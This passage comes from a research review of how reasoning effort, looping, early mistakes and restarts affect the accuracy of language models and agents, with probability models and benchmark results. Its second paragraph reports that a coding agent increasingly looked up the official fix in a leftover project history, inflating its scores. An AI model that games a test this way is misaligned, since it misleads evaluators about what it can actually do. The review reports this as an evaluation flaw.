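| Terminal tasks | GPT-5.6-sol | 76 of 89 (high) | 73 of 89 (xhigh) |

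Most of the gain comes from the first increase in effort, and the drops are small. GPT-5.6-sol attempted each terminal task once per setting. At the highest setting, it failed eight tasks that it had solved at the one below, and solved five that it had failed. If each of those 13 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 58 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues also ran agents four times per task on another set of problems, where such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

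The extra cost is much clearer. Among the programming tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the highest setting cost 4.5 times as much as the low one. Some of the gains from higher effort were also misleading. The original version of these tasks included a project history that contained the official fix, and the agent looked it up on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at the highest. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the agent's success rate at the highest setting fell from 77 to 59 percent.

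More thinking does little when a model lacks the information it needs. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered most questions about a collection of data without looking at the data, even at high effort, and the extra effort did not clearly change its accuracy. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate when the researchers spent 31 times as much on each question.

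The newest models can still gain a lot from more thinking on other tasks. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, found that the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with effort. GPT-6 Astra also improved, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

### A model of repair and loss

A model can lose right answers in some chains and still gain from thinking overall, if it repairs more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Suppose that each step turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability b = 0.02, and a right one into a wrong one with probability a = 0.01. If accuracy is p before a step, then after it accuracy is

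(1 − a)p + b(1 − p).

Accuracy stops changing when it reaches b/(a + b), which is 2/3 here. If it starts at p₀, then after n steps it is

2/3 + (p₀ − 2/3) × 0.97^n.

| Steps | Accuracy starting from 50% | Accuracy starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| 50 | 63.0% | 69.6% |
| 100 | 65.9% | 67.3% |

More thinking helps in one case and hurts in the other, although the chances of repairing a wrong answer and of spoiling a right one don't change between them. In both cases, each step is twice as likely to repair a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. But at 80 percent accuracy there are four right answers for every wrong one, so the next step spoils twice as many answers as it repairs, on average.

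*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to a system that asks a language model to revise its answer over several rounds. The system estimates a, b and p₀ for each question and skips the revisions if p₀ is above the limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same limit. In its setup, the language model sees only its latest answer in each round, so constant chances of repair and loss are plausible. Within a single chain of thought, the language model sees all its earlier reasoning, so these chances can change as it goes on. For instance, if it starts looping, the chance of repair may fall almost to zero.

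The chances of correcting or ruining an answer also vary between questions. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) reports that on some very hard problems, a model is more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. A majority vote over several chains can still find the right answer, because the right answers match while the wrong ones differ from one another.

The two-state model also shows that counting every lost answer as harm can be misleading. If accuracy starts at 50 percent, 93 percent of chains have the right answer at some point in the first 100 steps, but only 66 percent have it at the end. Caldarella and colleagues' method would class the 27 percent that found the right answer and lost it as harmful overthinking, even though the 100 steps raised accuracy by 16 points.

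When accuracy starts at 80 percent and there is no verifier, the model should stop at its first answer. A cold restart would take more steps to produce another first answer that is also right 80 percent of the time. With a verifier, the search ends at the first right answer, so the model can't go on to replace it with a wrong one. Correcting a wrong answer then takes another 50 steps on average. Suppose a new attempt takes s steps to reach its first answer, which is right half of the time. Restarting after every wrong first answer takes an average of 2s steps per success, so it is faster than continuing if s is less than 25.

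### Deciding when to stop

Outside such a model, nobody knows exactly how accurate the current answer is or how much more reasoning would improve it. Ehab and colleagues treat the choice as an optimal stopping problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses between taking what is available now and accepting a penalty to wait for something better. After each paragraph of reasoning, their system either has the model answer or lets it continue. The reward is the accuracy of the answer minus λ for every token used. If λ is 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a right answer by at least one percentage point.

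Let A(i) be the chance that an answer after paragraph i would be right, and V(i) the value of deciding as well as possible from there on, leaving out the cost of tokens already used. Then

V(i) = max{A(i), E[V(i + 1) − λ × tokens in paragraph i + 1]}.

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a decision now in terms of the best decisions later. The model should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second. Suppose that each step in the two-state model takes 100 tokens and λ is 0.00001, so a step must add at least 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A model that starts at 50 percent accuracy should then continue for 53 steps, until it reaches about 63 percent, while one that starts at 80 percent should stop at once.

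Many earlier methods estimate whether the current answer is right and stop when the estimate passes a fixed threshold. Ehab and colleagues prove that this can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even if the estimate is perfect. Their proof uses two kinds of chain. Suppose, for example, that half of the chains will certainly be right after one more token, and the other half will run for 1,000 more tokens and be wrong. An answer now would be right 5 percent of the time in either case. If λ is 0.001, continuing only the promising chains earns an average of 0.52. A threshold can't separate the two kinds because their current accuracy is the same, so it must either stop them all, which earns 0.05, or continue them all, which earns about zero.

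To learn a stopping policy, Ehab and colleagues generated reasoning chains for about 40,000 mathematics problems, cut each chain after every paragraph, and checked the answer the model gave at each cut. They then trained a small addition to the model that converts its internal state at the end of a paragraph into a probability of stopping. The policy needs the answer key only during training.

With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the policy cut the average chain on grade-school problems from 1,219 tokens to 496, while accuracy fell from 88.7 to 88.0 percent. On MATH-500, it shortened the chains by more than half without lowering accuracy. On the harder AIME problems, it saved only 7 percent of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 48.0 to 47.1 percent. With gpt-oss-20b, it shortened the MATH-500 chains by about a third, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

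These are mostly savings in tokens, far from the 9-point gain that seems possible in hindsight. The MATH-500 result also overstates the policy's benefit, because Ehab and colleagues forced an immediate answer even after full chains. On some problems the DeepSeek model works out the solution only in its response, and it scored higher when they let it do so. They tested only mathematics, and only models of up to about 20 billion parameters.

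## Why do models loop or stay stuck, and can they restart themselves?

An attempt that is looping or stuck on an early mistake rarely recovers with more tokens. In principle, the model could notice the problem and start over. Whether that works depends on what caused the failure, since the same cause may still be present on the second try.

### How often models loop

Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. Every model looped at low temperature, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. The table gives the rates at temperature 0.

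| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

A response counts as looping only if it repeats the same 30 units of text at least 20 times. Under a looser rule, 10 units repeated 10 times, the looping rate for the smallest OpenThinker model would be 84 percent instead of 30. But when Pipis and colleagues read the responses that only the looser rule counted, nearly all were false alarms, such as responses where the model had good reason to write a formula many times.

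The last three rows are the most informative. The OpenThinker models learned by imitating chains of thought written by QwQ-32B. A perfect imitator would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B, in 4 percent of responses, so most of the smallest OpenThinker model's loops must come from what it failed to learn. Harder problems also caused more loops. The smallest model looped on 51 percent of attempts at the hardest third and 13 percent at the easiest third.

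The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeatedly wrote that they were about to present it. Such an attempt should be stopped rather than restarted, because it already contains the answer.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports severe repetition in both closed and open models. Loops of repeated statements were much more common in reasoning models than in other language models, while loops of repeated numbers were equally common in both. The reasoning began to repeat itself before the wording did, so a program that looks for repeated text will detect a loop late.

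### How an easy step displaces a hard one

Suppose at some point in a proof, the teacher's chains take the correct next step 70 percent of the time and restate a known fact the other 30 percent. The correct step differs from problem to problem, and a small model may be unable to tell which of several plausible steps is right. Restating a fact is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every problem.

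Training pushes the model to give high probability to whatever the teacher wrote next. If the model can't distinguish between n candidates for the correct step, the best it can do is divide the 70 percent equally among them. In general, if the teacher takes the easy step with probability p, the model gives

easy step: p
each candidate for the correct step: (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and five candidates, the easy step of restating a fact keeps its 30 percent probability, but the correct step falls from 70 percent to 14 percent. Greedy decoding then always restates the fact, although the teacher usually moved on. With this p, three candidates are enough to make restating the most likely step. Because restating a fact changes nothing, the model soon faces the same choice with about the same probabilities and restates the fact again.

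Pipis and colleagues found a loop of this kind on a problem about sorting twelve letters into pairs. The smallest OpenThinker model kept repeating that each pair forms a word with its letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its reasoning just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from the model and its teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a key insight, compared with one of the small model's. Both models continued from the same text, so the difference comes from the probabilities each had learned.

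This also explains why a higher temperature reduces loops without making chains efficient. In the example with five candidates, the model takes the correct step with probability 0.02 at temperature 0.2, 0.10 at temperature 0.5 and 0.14 at temperature 1. If every other choice leads back to the same decision, it needs about 50, 10 and 7 tries on average. The teacher needs 1.4 tries at temperature 1. Raising the model's temperature further hardly helps, because it can at most make all six options equally likely, which gives the correct step a probability of one in six.

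Pipis and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small network trained to find its way through a graph. Only one of the five paths from a junction led to the goal, and the network couldn't learn which. With greedy decoding, it mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. At temperature 1, it reached the goal 72 percent of the time, but its routes averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Similarly, the OpenThinker models largely stopped looping at high temperature but wrote longer responses than their teacher.

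### Errors that recur

Models can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the graph task, the training examples followed randomly chosen paths among the five and went back to the start after each dead end. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 20 percent, but the trained network gave some paths a few percentage points more and others a few less.

Such small errors did harm mainly because they persisted when the network returned to the junction. The network's top-ranked path stayed the same on 80 percent of consecutive visits, so greedy decoding kept entering the same dead end and reached the goal in only 44 percent of cases. The second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60 percent of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never takes that path, so the persistence can't come only from the network copying its own earlier choices.

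Here a higher temperature actually fixed the looping. At temperature 1, the network almost always reached the goal, with routes as short as the teacher's, because random draws easily outweigh a difference of a few percentage points. The network also stopped looping, even with greedy decoding, when the training examples slightly favored paths not yet tried.

Loops tend to strengthen once they begin. In two looping chains from the smallest OpenThinker model, the probability of the most likely next token climbed towards 1 as the repetition continued. Pipis and colleagues produced the same build-up in the original graph task by making one training example in a thousand a pure loop. The hazard of a looping attempt therefore falls towards zero, and in that case the classical theory favors a restart.

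### Early mistakes that persist

Chen and colleagues measured how often models get stuck on a wrong early commitment, or thinking trap. They collected reasoning chains from four open models on math problems that at least one of the models had failed. They gave each chain and the right answer to another language model, which marked the earliest error that constrained the rest of the reasoning. Two people checked 100 of these labels, with 93 percent agreement.

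By this measure, 89 percent of 484 failed chains contained a trap. The share was 93 percent for the smallest model (4 billion parameters) and 80 percent for the largest (120 billion). Forty-four percent of the traps came in the first fifth of the chain.

The 89 percent figure is less striking than it seems, because the problems were hard by design and a judge who knows that an answer is wrong can nearly always find a first serious error. The labels are also noisy. In 406 of 4,680 chains, the judge reported that the model fell into a trap and never escaped, yet the final answer was right.

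Resampling gives better evidence that the early error itself causes the failure. When Chen and colleagues cut chains from gpt-oss-20b just before the trap, 17.5 percent of the new continuations reached the right answer. When they kept the error and cut later, at a point where the model had tried to check or rethink its work, only 6.7 percent did. The other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. The comparison did not include cold restarts, so we can't tell from it whether keeping the sound beginning of a chain is better than discarding everything.

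On a new problem, nobody can show the judge the right answer. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read a chain and predict where the trap is and how likely the chain is to recover if it simply continues. They had estimated the chance of recovery for each training chain by sampling 36 continuations from points after the trap. The resulting controller follows three rules:

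- If the predicted chance of recovery is at least 60 percent, it leaves the chain alone.
- If the chance is between 10 and 60 percent, it cuts the chain before the trap and resamples with the usual settings.
- If the chance is 10 percent or less, it makes the same cut but either raises the temperature to 1 or adds a few lines telling the model to rethink the problem from scratch.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and science problems.

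| Model | Ordinary attempts | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.6% | 79.2% |

These gains required 31 percent more tokens overall. They are also modest, partly because traps are hard to locate. When the controller detected a trap, it identified the right paragraph 29 percent of the time and came within three paragraphs 55 percent of the time. For gpt-oss-20b, cutting at a fixed point in the chain was only about one percentage point worse than cutting at the predicted trap.

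Restarting too readily lowered accuracy. On four of the five problem sets, gpt-oss-20b averaged 71.5 percent without intervention and 73.9 percent with the controller. When the researchers ignored the predicted chance of recovery and cut every chain with a detected trap, accuracy fell to 69.1 percent, presumably because some of those chains were about to recover or had no real trap.

### Training a model to give up

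In Re², Wang and colleagues let the reasoning model itself decide whether to restart. They first took wrong chains from two small models, kept the beginning of each, and had the model finish it again. For most of these chains, keeping just the first fifth lowered accuracy well below that of a fresh start.

In training, the model writes eight chains for each problem. The researchers cut each one at a random point, and the model then writes eight continuations from there. A continuation earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It can also end with the sentence "It's better to redo the question", and the reward is then an estimate of the chance that starting over would succeed. The estimate comes from the continuations of the other seven chains. If a is the share of these that end in a right answer, s is the share that end in a restart, and the model may try at most R times,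 then

reward for restarting = a × (1 − s^R) / (1 − s).

Wang and colleagues set R to 5. If 40 percent of the other continuations are right, 30 percent are wrong and 30 percent end in a restart, the reward for restarting is 0.57, so the model gains by restarting whenever its chance of success on the current path is below 57 percent. This is the same comparison between continuing and restarting as in the classical theory, but with a limit on attempts instead of tokens. The reward doesn't depend on length, so the model has no incentive to restart early to save tokens.

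The share of attempts that ended in a restart rose from 0.5 percent to more than 30 percent. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy on five test sets was 2.7 to 5.8 points higher than after DAPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with about the same number of training tokens. The models restarted most on the hardest questions. On questions the original model had never answered correctly, the trained model almost always restarted, while the model trained with DAPO often gave a wrong answer.

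Part of the gain comes from extra computation at test time, because the system keeps sampling until an attempt ends in an answer. Each answer takes 1.4 attempts on average if 30 percent of attempts end in a restart, and 20 on a question where 95 percent do. Wang and colleagues also compared Re² with DAPO at equal numbers of samples, counting every abandoned attempt as a sample and taking a majority vote over the answers. Re² could do worse than DAPO with few samples, and it was consistently ahead only with more than 64.

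### The old attempt in view

Re² deletes the abandoned text, so each new attempt is independent of the last. A self-restart keeps that text in the context, so the guarantees of restart theory don't apply. If independent attempts each succeed with probability 0.4, three in a row fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22. In a self-restart, the model makes its second and third attempts with the earlier failures in its context. If each of those attempts then fails with probability 0.9, all three fail with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.49.

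The AIME problem about multiples of 22 is an example of this. The smallest OpenThinker model correctly worked out that the odd-position digits must add up to 18, and so must the even-position digits. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which is not one of the available digits. The model noticed the contradiction but repeated the mistake about five more times.

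Pipis and colleagues cut this chain at the first contradiction and sampled 50 new continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. The teacher corrected the mistake in all 50, and the small model in 19. So recovery was still possible after the failed reasoning, at least for a stronger model.

Later in the same chain, after several failed restarts and a new mistake, the small model got stuck listing sets of three digits. When the teacher continued greedily from that point, it looped every time. The confused text may have made the teacher's reasoning more confused. But the two cuts fall at different steps of the problem, so this one example can't separate the effect of the old text from the difficulty of the step.

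In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the text by giving models the same problems with and without a failed solution in the prompt. They told the models to check the failed solution before solving the problem. They tested 11 models on eight tasks, using problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. The table shows accuracy for five of the models on 13 AIME 2025 problems.

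| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52% | 19% |

The strongest models lost little, and on some other problem sets they lost nothing. For gpt-oss-20b, the loss is large enough to make a second try much less useful. If all the problems were equally hard and a verifier checked each answer, two attempts would solve 77 percent of them if the attempts were independent, but 61 percent if the model could see the first attempt while making the second.

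Labeling the draft as incorrect in the prompt did not remove the effect. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the new expressions were still closer in structure to the wrong draft than expressions written without it were. When gpt-oss-20b revised its own answer over several rounds, its accuracy gradually fell, whereas a majority vote over independent answers became more accurate as the number of answers grew. In most of these experiments, the drafts were in the prompt and could come from another model, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether a model can restart itself within one chain of thought.

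A failed attempt also contains information that a cold restart discards. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, worked out when a model can benefit from that information. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, with two options at each step and only one of them right. Independent random attempts succeed about once in a million. If the model could identify its first wrong step after each failure and never take it again, it would fail only 10 times on average before succeeding. But if it notices only errors in the second half of each attempt, its chance of getting the first step right doesn't improve for roughly the first thousand tries.

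The favorable result assumes that the model never resumes from a beginning it has already rejected. Wolf and colleagues found that real models often do, and that this accounts for many of their failures. They also measured how each self-correction changed a small model's chance of success on AIME 2025, using only chains that ended in a right answer. Most corrections changed it little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. Unlike a SAT solver's learned clauses, a model's diagnosis of its own mistake may be wrong.

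Cheng and colleagues tried to train gpt-oss-20b to start over with the old text still in the prompt. Each training example with a wrong draft combined a check in which the model had correctly rejected the draft with a solution it had written without seeing the draft. On AIME 2024 problems with a wrong draft in the prompt, accuracy rose from 17.5 to 40.6 percent, still short of the 51.9 percent the original model reached with no draft. On AIME 2025 it rose only from 18.8 to 20.7 percent. The trained model also became worse at using correct drafts.

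## Does a fresh start beat continuing on the same budget?

A cold restart removes the failed attempt from the model's view, but the tokens already spent don't come back. As before, restarting after t tokens with r left pays only if a new attempt's chance of success, F(r), is larger than the current attempt's, C(t, r). Both follow from the hazard λ, where Π means that the terms are multiplied together:

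F(r) = 1 − Π (1 − λ(u)), for u from 1 to r

C(t, r) = 1 − Π (1 − λ(u)), for u from t + 1 to t + r.

With a budget of r more tokens, a new attempt has the hazards of its first r tokens, and the current attempt has those of its next r. Continuing is therefore at least as good at every point if the hazard never falls, while restarting is at least as good if the hazard never rises and restarting has no overhead.

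The classical theory minimizes the average time to success, but the strategy that does this can be the worse choice on a limited budget. Suppose an attempt succeeds at 1,000 tokens with probability 0.2 and otherwise at 10,000. Restarting every 1,000 tokens lowers the average number of tokens to success from 8,200 to 5,000. But with a budget of 10,000 tokens, an uninterrupted attempt always succeeds, while there is an 11 percent chance that all ten short attempts fail.

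### Why no cutoff is always best

Suppose a budget of B tokens has room for k full runs of c tokens and a last run of r tokens. Jain and Vedam give the chance that at least one of them succeeds as

1 − (1 − F(c))^k × (1 − F(r)).

No cutoff c shorter than the budget is best for every distribution. If every attempt succeeds at exactly c + 1 tokens, one uninterrupted attempt always succeeds and a search with cutoff c never does. Restarting does better when each attempt either succeeds at c tokens, with probability p, or never succeeds. One uninterrupted attempt then succeeds with probability p, while at least one of k runs with cutoff c succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and k = 3, restarting raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.66.

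Watching the current attempt doesn't solve the problem if it shows only that no success has come yet. Jain and Vedam's two imaginary tasks, one on which the next call always succeeds and one on which only a first call ever can, look identical up to that point. Choosing at random whether to continue helps only a little. If a policy continues with probability α, it loses a 1 − α chance of success on the first task. On the second, where a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, it loses pα. Setting α = 1/(1 + p) minimizes the larger loss, which is then p/(1 + p). For p = 0.5, the policy should continue two times in three, and its chance of success on either task is 33 percentage points lower than with the right choice. More computation on the same history can't reduce this loss. Reducing it requires data from earlier attempts, or a sign of progress that differs between the two tasks.

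### Cutting chains and starting over

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Yigit Utku Bulut compared continuing with restarting on 89 mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty. The models were compressed versions of Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, small enough to run on a personal computer. Each model generated one reasoning chain of up to 16,384 tokens per problem, for a total of 178 chains. Bulut cut each chain at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations from each cut, with 1,024 more tokens for reasoning and a short allowance for the answer. Each model also made four fresh attempts at each problem with budgets of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

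The success rate of the 1,024-token continuations jumps at the cut where the rest of the solution first fits within that limit. When Bulut allowed continuations of 4,096 tokens, Ministral-3 solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the chain. Without the fresh attempts for comparison, the jump would look like a sudden breakthrough, as if the model had just had a crucial idea.

The table sorts the 178 pairs, counting a problem as solved when at least three in four attempts succeed.

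| Result | Ministral-3 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved from the first 16 tokens of the chain | 17 | 26 |
| Solved by fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens | 33 | 4 |
| Solved only from the last cut | 8 | 0 |
| Solved from a later cut, with no large advantage over fresh attempts | 2 | 3 |
| Solved from a cut, with a large advantage over fresh attempts | 0 | 1 |
| Not solved | 29 | 55 |

A large advantage means a success rate at least 50 percentage points above that of fresh attempts with the same total number of tokens. Only one pair had a large advantage on a problem that fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens did not solve. That could be luck, because a beginning with a 50 percent chance of success succeeds in at least three of four tries 31 percent of the time.

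Long beginnings did save tokens. Bulut examined 13 of Ministral-3's chains where continuations succeeded reliably only from the last cut. For nine of them, fresh attempts had the same total number of tokens, and continuing won every time, by a median of 31 points. For the other four, fresh attempts had about 1,000 fewer tokens, and continuing won two and tied two. With 8,192 tokens, fresh attempts solved 11 of the 13 problems, so a good beginning rarely led to a solution that a fresh attempt couldn't find.

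The nine wins are weaker evidence about when to restart than they seem. Sampling a chain up to some token and then continuing it is the same as sampling one whole attempt, so averaged over all chains, continuations must succeed exactly as often as fresh attempts with the same total tokens. A chain that beats a fresh start in this comparison is better than average. Bulut selected these 13 chains because at least six of eight continuations succeeded, which excluded any chain stuck on an early mistake.

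In another respect, the comparison favors restarting because it gives the fresh attempt all the tokens the old chain had used, which a real restart would not recover. With only 1,024 tokens left, a restart would have had little chance on these problems, because Ministral-3 solved none of them from scratch with that budget.

In Re², Wang and colleagues did the opposite and continued only from the beginnings of wrong chains. By the same averaging argument, these beginnings should do worse than a fresh start, so the informative result is that the damage appeared early, usually within the first fifth of the chain. Neither experiment measures the success rate of a policy that has to decide whether to restart before anyone knows how the chain will end.

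Many partial solutions also have an intermediate chance of success. Bulut ran four more continuations at each of 148 cuts where one to three of the first four had succeeded. At 55 of these cuts, three to five of the eight continuations succeeded.

### Two models that respond differently to budget

The fresh attempts show two kinds of failure. Among the problems each model couldn't solve almost at once, the share Ministral-3 solved rose from zero to 79 percent with more tokens, while the share Gemma-4 solved stayed at 10 to 12 percent.

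The hazard does not appear to fall in Ministral-3's figures. At successive budgets, the model solved 19 percent, 32 percent and then 62 percent of the problems left unsolved at the previous budget. Each interval is twice as long as the last, so it solved roughly a fifth of the remaining problems per 1,024 tokens throughout. This rate is only a rough guide to the hazard of a single attempt, because it counts problems solved reliably. But if attempts behave similarly, a cutoff at 1,024 tokens would discard work just before it began to produce solutions.

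For Gemma-4, Bulut concludes that neither continuing nor restarting helps. The claim about continuing is well supported, but whether restarting helps depends on how often individual attempts succeed. A problem that the model solves in one attempt out of four counts as unsolved here, yet eight independent attempts would solve it 90 percent of the time. If longer attempts are no more successful than short ones, the same tokens are better used for several short attempts, unless the chance of success is almost zero. Bulut did not test repeated short attempts with a verifier.

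### A cutoff for coding agents

Jain and Vedam ran 194 attempts at 19 issues in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. They began with seven issues and two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and gave each model five attempts of up to 30 calls at each issue. They used the call at which each attempt first passed the tests to calculate how each restart cutoff would have performed with a total budget of 30 calls. Cutoffs of 16 to 20 calls performed best for Luna. They then tested the 16-call cutoff on DeepSeek's attempts and on Luna's attempts at 12 new issues.

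| Issues and model | Restart after 16 calls | One attempt of 30 calls | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7, Luna | 85.14% | 82.86% | +2.29 |
| First 7, DeepSeek | 26.29% | 68.57% | −42.29 |
| 7 new, Luna | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| 5 new and harder, Luna | 0% | 4% | −4.00 |

Luna's gain comes from a single attempt. Six of its 35 attempts were still running at call 16, and all six went on to fail. Five of them were on an issue that Luna never solved, so restarting could not help. The sixth was on an issue that Luna solved within nine calls in its other four attempts. A fresh attempt at that issue would succeed with probability 4/5, which adds 0.8 successes per 35 attempts, or 2.29 percentage points.

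For DeepSeek, 27 attempts were still running at call 16, and 16 of them passed by call 30, so C(16, 14) was about 0.59 on these attempts. Based on the recorded completion times, F(14) was about 0.04, so replacing all 27 with fresh attempts of 14 calls would have produced about one success.

Even on Luna's first seven issues, the cutoff helped only because Jain and Vedam had chosen it after seeing the results. When they tested each issue in turn with a cutoff chosen from the other six, the success rate fell to 75.54 percent. The main cause was an issue that Luna solved in all five attempts, taking 8 to 16 calls. The cutoff chosen from the other six issues was 10 calls, and only one of the five attempts had passed by then. The Luby schedules they tried did even worse. On DeepSeek, these schedules never succeeded because none of their runs was long enough.

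These results fit the theory, since the hazard did not fall over the calls that mattered. DeepSeek passed in 8 of 35 attempts (23 percent) during the first 16 calls, and in 16 of the remaining 27 (59 percent) during the next 14. Luna's pooled hazard did drop, from 29 successes in 35 attempts to none in six, but mainly because one issue was too hard, and a restart can't exploit a difference between problems. On the five harder issues, the only success in 25 attempts came at call 23.

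Results from longer attempts were also inconclusive. Jain and Vedam gave Luna 20 new attempts of up to 60 calls at four of the hardest issues. One passed, at call 17, and seventeen ended because the agent sent three invalid commands in a row. Two attempts of 30 calls would have solved 9 percent of these issues on average, compared with 5 percent for one attempt of 60, but only because a second attempt could use the calls left over when the first ended this way. Restarting is clearly right in that case, because the first attempt can no longer succeed.

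They also tried replacing only the conversation after three invalid commands. The agent kept its edited files and received the original issue with a summary of the changes. None of the 20 attempts with this treatment passed, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57 percent. Invalid commands no longer ended the attempts, but every attempt then ran out of calls.

Small samples limit what these results can establish. With five attempts per issue, none of the 103 comparisons between continuing and restarting was statistically clear, although the total loss for DeepSeek was. The budget is a more basic limit, since 30 calls leave room for only one restart after call 16. The logistics search gained so much from restarts because its budget allowed a hundred short runs. Neither Bulut nor Jain and Vedam tested anything comparable on a reasoning model. Bulut's models are also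 far smaller than current frontier models, and 60 calls is short for an agent on a large task.

### Web search agents

The largest reported gains from cold restarts come from agents that search the web. The questions in the BrowseComp benchmark require long searches, and an agent can fill its context window (the most text a model can take in at once) before it has an answer. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compared several remedies, each applied when the window was 80 percent full. Discarding all earlier searches and starting again raised the score from 51.4 to 67.6, while replacing them with a summary raised it to 60.2. Restarting also matched the score from running independent attempts in parallel, and it took far fewer steps.

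Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSwing*, ran a similar comparison with three models on 200 BrowseComp questions. Their restarted agents kept only the original question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with a limit of 400 turns. (A turn is one step of reasoning, one tool call and its result.)

| Model | No intervention | Cold restart | Keep the last five turns |
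|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5 | 50.5 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.5 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 48.0 | 58.0 | 53.0 |

The first two columns compare unequal budgets. An agent without intervention has to stop when its window is full, even if it has turns left, so C(t, r) is zero and any fresh attempt is an improvement. In the DeepSeek report, more than 20 percent of cases exceeded the window, and the gain was 16 points. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), about 15 percent of attempts by Qwen3.5-122B exceeded it, and restarting raised the model's score from 40.25 to 46.50. In both cases, the whole gain could have come from attempts that had no room to continue. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) required restarts to fit within the original limit on tool calls and reports gains of about 10 points on the English and Chinese versions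 of BrowseComp.

The last column gives a fairer comparison because the agent continues with its recent work in view. The cold restart beat continuing for two models and lost for the third, by margins of 4 to 12 questions out of 200. So for these agents, a fresh start is at least competitive with continuing.

Restarting worked by making answers more accurate rather than by producing more of them. Feng and colleagues split the success rate into the chance that an agent answers within the limit and the chance that its answer is right. On 122 hard questions, gpt-oss-120b with cold restarts answered 51 and got 35 right (69%). When it kept its last five turns, it answered 91 and got 43 right (47%). The restarted agents were still more accurate on questions that every method answered, so the accuracy gap doesn't come only from skipping the hardest questions. Accuracy also fell when more text built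 up before each restart, which suggests that a long history makes the final answer worse.

If each run after a restart has the same chance η of reaching an answer, then N runs reach one with probability

1 − (1 − η)^N.

Restarting therefore needs a large total budget. With few turns, cold restarts gained little, and some methods that shorten the history did worse than no intervention. Feng and colleagues treat the runs as independent. This is only approximately true, because if the first run fails on a question, the next is more likely to fail too.

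A cold restart can also discard a discovery. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.2 had followed several wrong guesses while trying to identify a rapper, but had just found a useful clue. Restarting lost the clue and a summary preserved a wrong guess, but keeping the last five turns led to the answer. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a reset helps when old material keeps the agent from trying a new path but hurts when the answer depends on combining evidence found at different times.

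Several methods try to get both benefits. Feng and colleagues let the agent try all three options for three turns each and then choose one, which raised the scores to between 60.0 and 62.5. *GLM-5* (2026) trimmed old turns between restarts, and did better than with restarts alone at every budget tested. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), agents propose candidate solutions and store them in a shared database. After more than five candidates in a row without improvement, clearing the agent's context while keeping the database made an improvement more likely, and larger on average.

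### Cold restarts in reasoning models and coding agents

Re² provides the clearest positive result for chains of thought. Wang and colleagues report that the model trained to restart was correct 82 percent of the time on questions that a conventionally trained model answered correctly 51 percent of the time. If those questions were all equally hard, two independent attempts by the conventional model with a perfect verifier would solve 76 percent, and three would solve 88 percent. The model trained to restart scored between those two figures without a verifier, although it could use extra tokens whenever it restarted.

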